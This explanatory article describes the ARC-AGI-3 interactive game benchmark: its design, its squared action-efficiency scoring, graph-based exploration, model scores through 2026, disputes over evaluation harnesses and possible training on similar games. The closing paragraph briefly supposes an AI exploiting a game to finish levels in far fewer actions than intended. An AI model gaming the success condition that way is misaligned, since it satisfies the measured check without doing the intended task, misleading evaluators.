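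Most of the players are language models, which receive the screen as text and reply with a move. When the games came out, every leading model scored below 1%. By November, one had scored 100%, but only with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning.

### What the player knows at the start

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, describe a preview version of one of the games, ls20. The player moves in four directions. In the first level, the exit door opens only for a key of the right shape, so the player has to use an object that changes the key's shape. The second level adds items that refill the player's limited supply of steps, and the third makes the key's colour matter too. In the eighth level, the player can see only part of the map.

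A new player knows none of this. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), sets out what each player gets:

| What the player has | What it must discover |
|---|---|
| A picture of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours | Which cells form objects, and which objects matter |
| A list of actions: up to five keys, undo, and clicking on a cell | What each action does |
| The instruction "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." | What counts as winning |
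| The number of the current level | How close it is to finishing the level |

After each move, a model receives only the new picture and the level number, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It isn't shown its score or told how the scoring works.

In MDP terms, the player knows the list of actions but not the transition probabilities or the reward function, as in the problems R-MAX was built for. The player is aware of every action, since it could press any available key or click on any of the 4,096 cells on its first turn. The technical report's statement that players must deal with "unknown unknowns" fits the state variables better than the actions. In ls20, every cell of the key is visible, but a player may have no variable for the key's shape until it sees the shape change, and no expert tells it that the variable exists.

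The reward is also unusually sparse. Nothing tells the player that it is on the right track until it completes a level.

### How the foundation built and tested the games

The foundation set up its own game studio with strict rules. A game may rely only on what the report calls core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" are not allowed. Each game has at least six levels, and the first is an easy tutorial. The developers also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions.

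To make winning by luck rare, the studio aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 attempts, and ran random players for up to a million steps to test them. The tutorials are easier, and a random player has a 1 in 355 chance of passing the first level of ls20.

The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game without instructions, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. People received a participation fee plus $5 for each game they solved. A typical attempt lasted about seven minutes.

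This process produced 135 games. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. Another 55 are for testing commercial models, and the last 55 are for the foundation's annual competition. These 110 private games are harder than the public ones and use different mechanics by design.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two out of ten people solved each one. This is much weaker than saying most people can solve them all.

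### Scoring by the number of actions

A player's score for a level is

(human actions / player's actions)²

The human figure comes from people who completed the level on their first attempt. The foundation ranks them by number of actions and takes someone at or near the middle, such as the third best of four or five. At launch it had used the second-best of the ten testers, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains. For a level that takes a person 10 actions, the scores are:

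| Player's actions | 10 | 12 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for the level | 100% | 69% | 25% | 4% | 1% |

The last column is the technical report's example, but it could hardly occur in the official test. To save money, the foundation stops a model after about five times the number of actions a human takes, so a model that needed 100 actions would score zero.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the fifth has five times the weight of the first, and a player who completes only the first two at human speed gets 20%. A player who beats the human figure on a level can score above 100% on it, up to 115% according to the report's text and 132% according to its formula, but the score for the whole game can't exceed 100%. A player who scores 100% on a game has therefore completed every level about as efficiently as a good human beginner, though possibly slower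 on some levels and faster on others.

Most people would score far less than 100%. OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A player who completed every level with 1.44 times as many actions as the human figure would get the same score. The scoring rule makes it very unlikely that people reliably score above 90%, as Alberto claims in the newsletter article *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

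### Graph-based exploration

A player can complete many levels without any idea of the goal. Rudakov and colleagues' program keeps a map of the pictures it has seen and tries whatever it hasn't tried yet:

1. It divides the picture into areas of a single colour and treats each area as one thing to click on.
2. It hides anything that looks like a status bar. Otherwise, a counter of remaining steps would make almost every picture look like a new state.
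3. It sorts the areas into five groups by how likely they are to be buttons, based on size, shape and colour.
4. It records every picture as a state, and every action as a link from one state to the next.
5. It tries an untested action from the most promising group. If the current state has none left, it takes the shortest known route to a state that does. When no such state remains, it includes the next group.

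This is close to R-MAX but needs far fewer visits, because the same action in the same state always has the same result in these games. The program needs to try each action only once in each state. It also needs no training.

Rudakov and colleagues tested the program on six preview games with 52 levels. The table gives the number of levels each method completed, using the median of five runs for all but the language model:

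| Method | Private games | Public games |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions, 4,000 per game | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 writing programs to play, about 4,000 actions per game | 5 | – |
| Graph-based exploration, 4,000 actions per game | 10 | 9 |
| Graph-based exploration, full eight-hour run | 16 | 14 |

The language model, an older one from 2025, did slightly worse than random play. In the official preview competition, the graph program came third, completing 12 levels. A bug made it repeat actions that reset the game.

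The program failed on later levels of ls20 and another game because there were too many states to visit. It would also fail if the same action could have different results, or if part of the state were hidden. And it learns almost nothing about the goal. When it wins, it has found one winning picture but not what made that picture a win, so it has to start searching again on the next level.

The preview competition ranked programs by how many levels they completed. The 2026 scoring gives much less credit for this kind of search, because it can use up to 96,000 actions per game in an eight-hour run, while a person needs about 50 for even a long level.

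### From under 1% to 100%

The early failures show that a model can learn what its actions do without learning the goal. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts by two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* gives some examples. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never realised that the goal was to copy a picture in the corner by lining up the container before pouring. In another game, it found the right way to place objects but aimed for the wrong target and kept track of a progress bar that didn't exist.

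GPT-5.5 suggested that ls20 might be Breakout, an old arcade game about hitting bricks with a ball. A theory like this can go uncorrected for a long time, because almost all of the player's actions earn no reward whether the theory is right or wrong.

Later models improved quickly. The scores below are for the 55 games used to test commercial models. The standard harness gives every model the same basic software, while a provider adapter preserves the model's reasoning between moves.

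| Model | Date (2026) | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scores for October and November come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 without naming the harness. The harness was presumably the adapter, because the page's scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra match their adapter results.

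The foundation noticed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a small set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state and plan its moves. To do this, the model had to find the relevant state variables by itself, which was where the earlier models had most often gone wrong.

Tufa Labs won the foundation's 2026 competition with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and the winning programs are open source and can run offline. The same team had won the 2025 preview with 12.58%, using a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Agent Competition*. The 2026 runner-up, out of 4,923 teams, finished 1.40 points behind, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Nobody claimed the $700,000 prize for a perfect score. These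 scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because the teams built their programs for this test and played a different set of private games.

### How much the harness contributes

OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, said that the new model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 with a score of 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the same model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard software.

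According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model on the standard harness can carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapter also keeps the model's reasoning and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is enough for at most 42 pictures at one character per cell. A person needs about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, so even a model that played as well as a person would have lost the beginning of the level before reaching the end.

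OpenAI retained the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries. With these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder private games, so the higher public score doesn't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol had overtaken it. If the changes had helped GPT-5.6 Sol by the same factor on the private games, it would have scored about 22%.

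ARC Prize replied that it avoids settings specific to one provider in order to keep comparisons fair, as The Decoder reported. The dispute then turned on whether the foundation had used an older OpenAI interface that lacked features already available for Claude. By September, ARC Prize was publishing results from both kinds of harness. It also tested GPT-6 Astra with different limits on how much the model could reason:

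| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More reasoning helped a great deal on the standard harness but made almost no difference with the adapter, probably because much of the extra effort went into recovering conclusions the model had already reached and lost.

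The headline in The Next Web overstates the case, though, because the better model and the better memory both mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same help with its memory in July but scored only 38.3% on easier games. On the standard harness, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months.

The adapter is fairer for comparing a model with a person, because the people in San Francisco could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because each adapter is different. GPT-6.2 Astra is about two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with adapters, but 11 points behind it without them.

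The foundation was more worried about harnesses that contain advice about how to play than about adapters that only preserve memory. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games and then tested the harnesses on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but the score stayed at 0% on another game, BP35. The foundation concluded that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games.

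The example doesn't fully support this. According to the technical report, TR87 was not one of the three games the researchers had worked on, so the harness apparently did help with one unseen game. Its main feature, which let the model search the record of its past moves with Python code, was also fairly general. In December, a paper by Alexis Fox, one of the harness's creators, and co-authors won first place for best paper in the foundation's competition. Its approach gives a model its complete history to search with code.

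### Did the models practise on similar games?

A model could also do well because its developer trained it on games of the same kind. Keeping 110 games private prevents a model from memorising them, but doesn't stop a developer from making similar ones. A model can write new puzzles and attempt them, a program can check the answers, and the model can then train on its successful attempts. According to the technical report, this could produce millions of practice tasks, enough to remove much of the need to adapt to anything new.

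The foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not the developers intended it. Those tests contain static puzzles made of coloured grids, with a number for each colour. When the foundation gave the puzzles to Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test, so it must have learned the colour code in training. This is good evidence that the model's training data included ARC puzzles, but it is no evidence that later models were trained on imitations of ARC-AGI-3.

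Scores on the two newest tests are also hard to interpret. On ARC-AGI-2, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7%. On ARC-AGI-3, they scored 72.4% and 2.6%, so skill at static puzzles doesn't guarantee skill at the games. Practice on similar games, better memory over long tasks or a different harness could explain the gap between the two models on ARC-AGI-3.

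As evidence from outside the test, OpenAI mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data cutoff. But the cards' effects are written on them, so the model didn't have to discover the rules from scratch.

If a model had practised on imitations of these games, it would still have to work out each new game, but it would start with a good idea of what the goals tend to be. Its hypothesis space of rewards would already contain something close to the right answer, so a high score would be weaker evidence that it could discover an unfamiliar kind of goal.

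### What kind of goal the player has to discover

A single win usually leaves the goal uncertain. After the first level of ls20, a player might think it won by reaching the door, by visiting the object that changes the key, or by matching a shape. Later levels help distinguish between these theories, much as watching an expert in several environments narrows down the expert's reward function. The best models of late 2026 can narrow down the goal this way about as efficiently as a capable beginner.

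The games give players a lot of help. Each has a definite goal that its designers made discoverable, and players can reliably tell from the level number whether they have succeeded. A wrong guess normally wastes a few actions, and players can take back a move when the undo action is available. The robot arm carrying coffee has no similar way to tell whether it has understood its owner, and it can't undo a spill.

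There is also nobody in the games whose wishes the player could misread. The player only has to satisfy the condition that ends the level, whatever the designer intended. If an AI finds an exploit that completes a 20-action level in two actions, the foundation's scoring rules still count it as a win but limit the bonus so that it doesn't distort the total.
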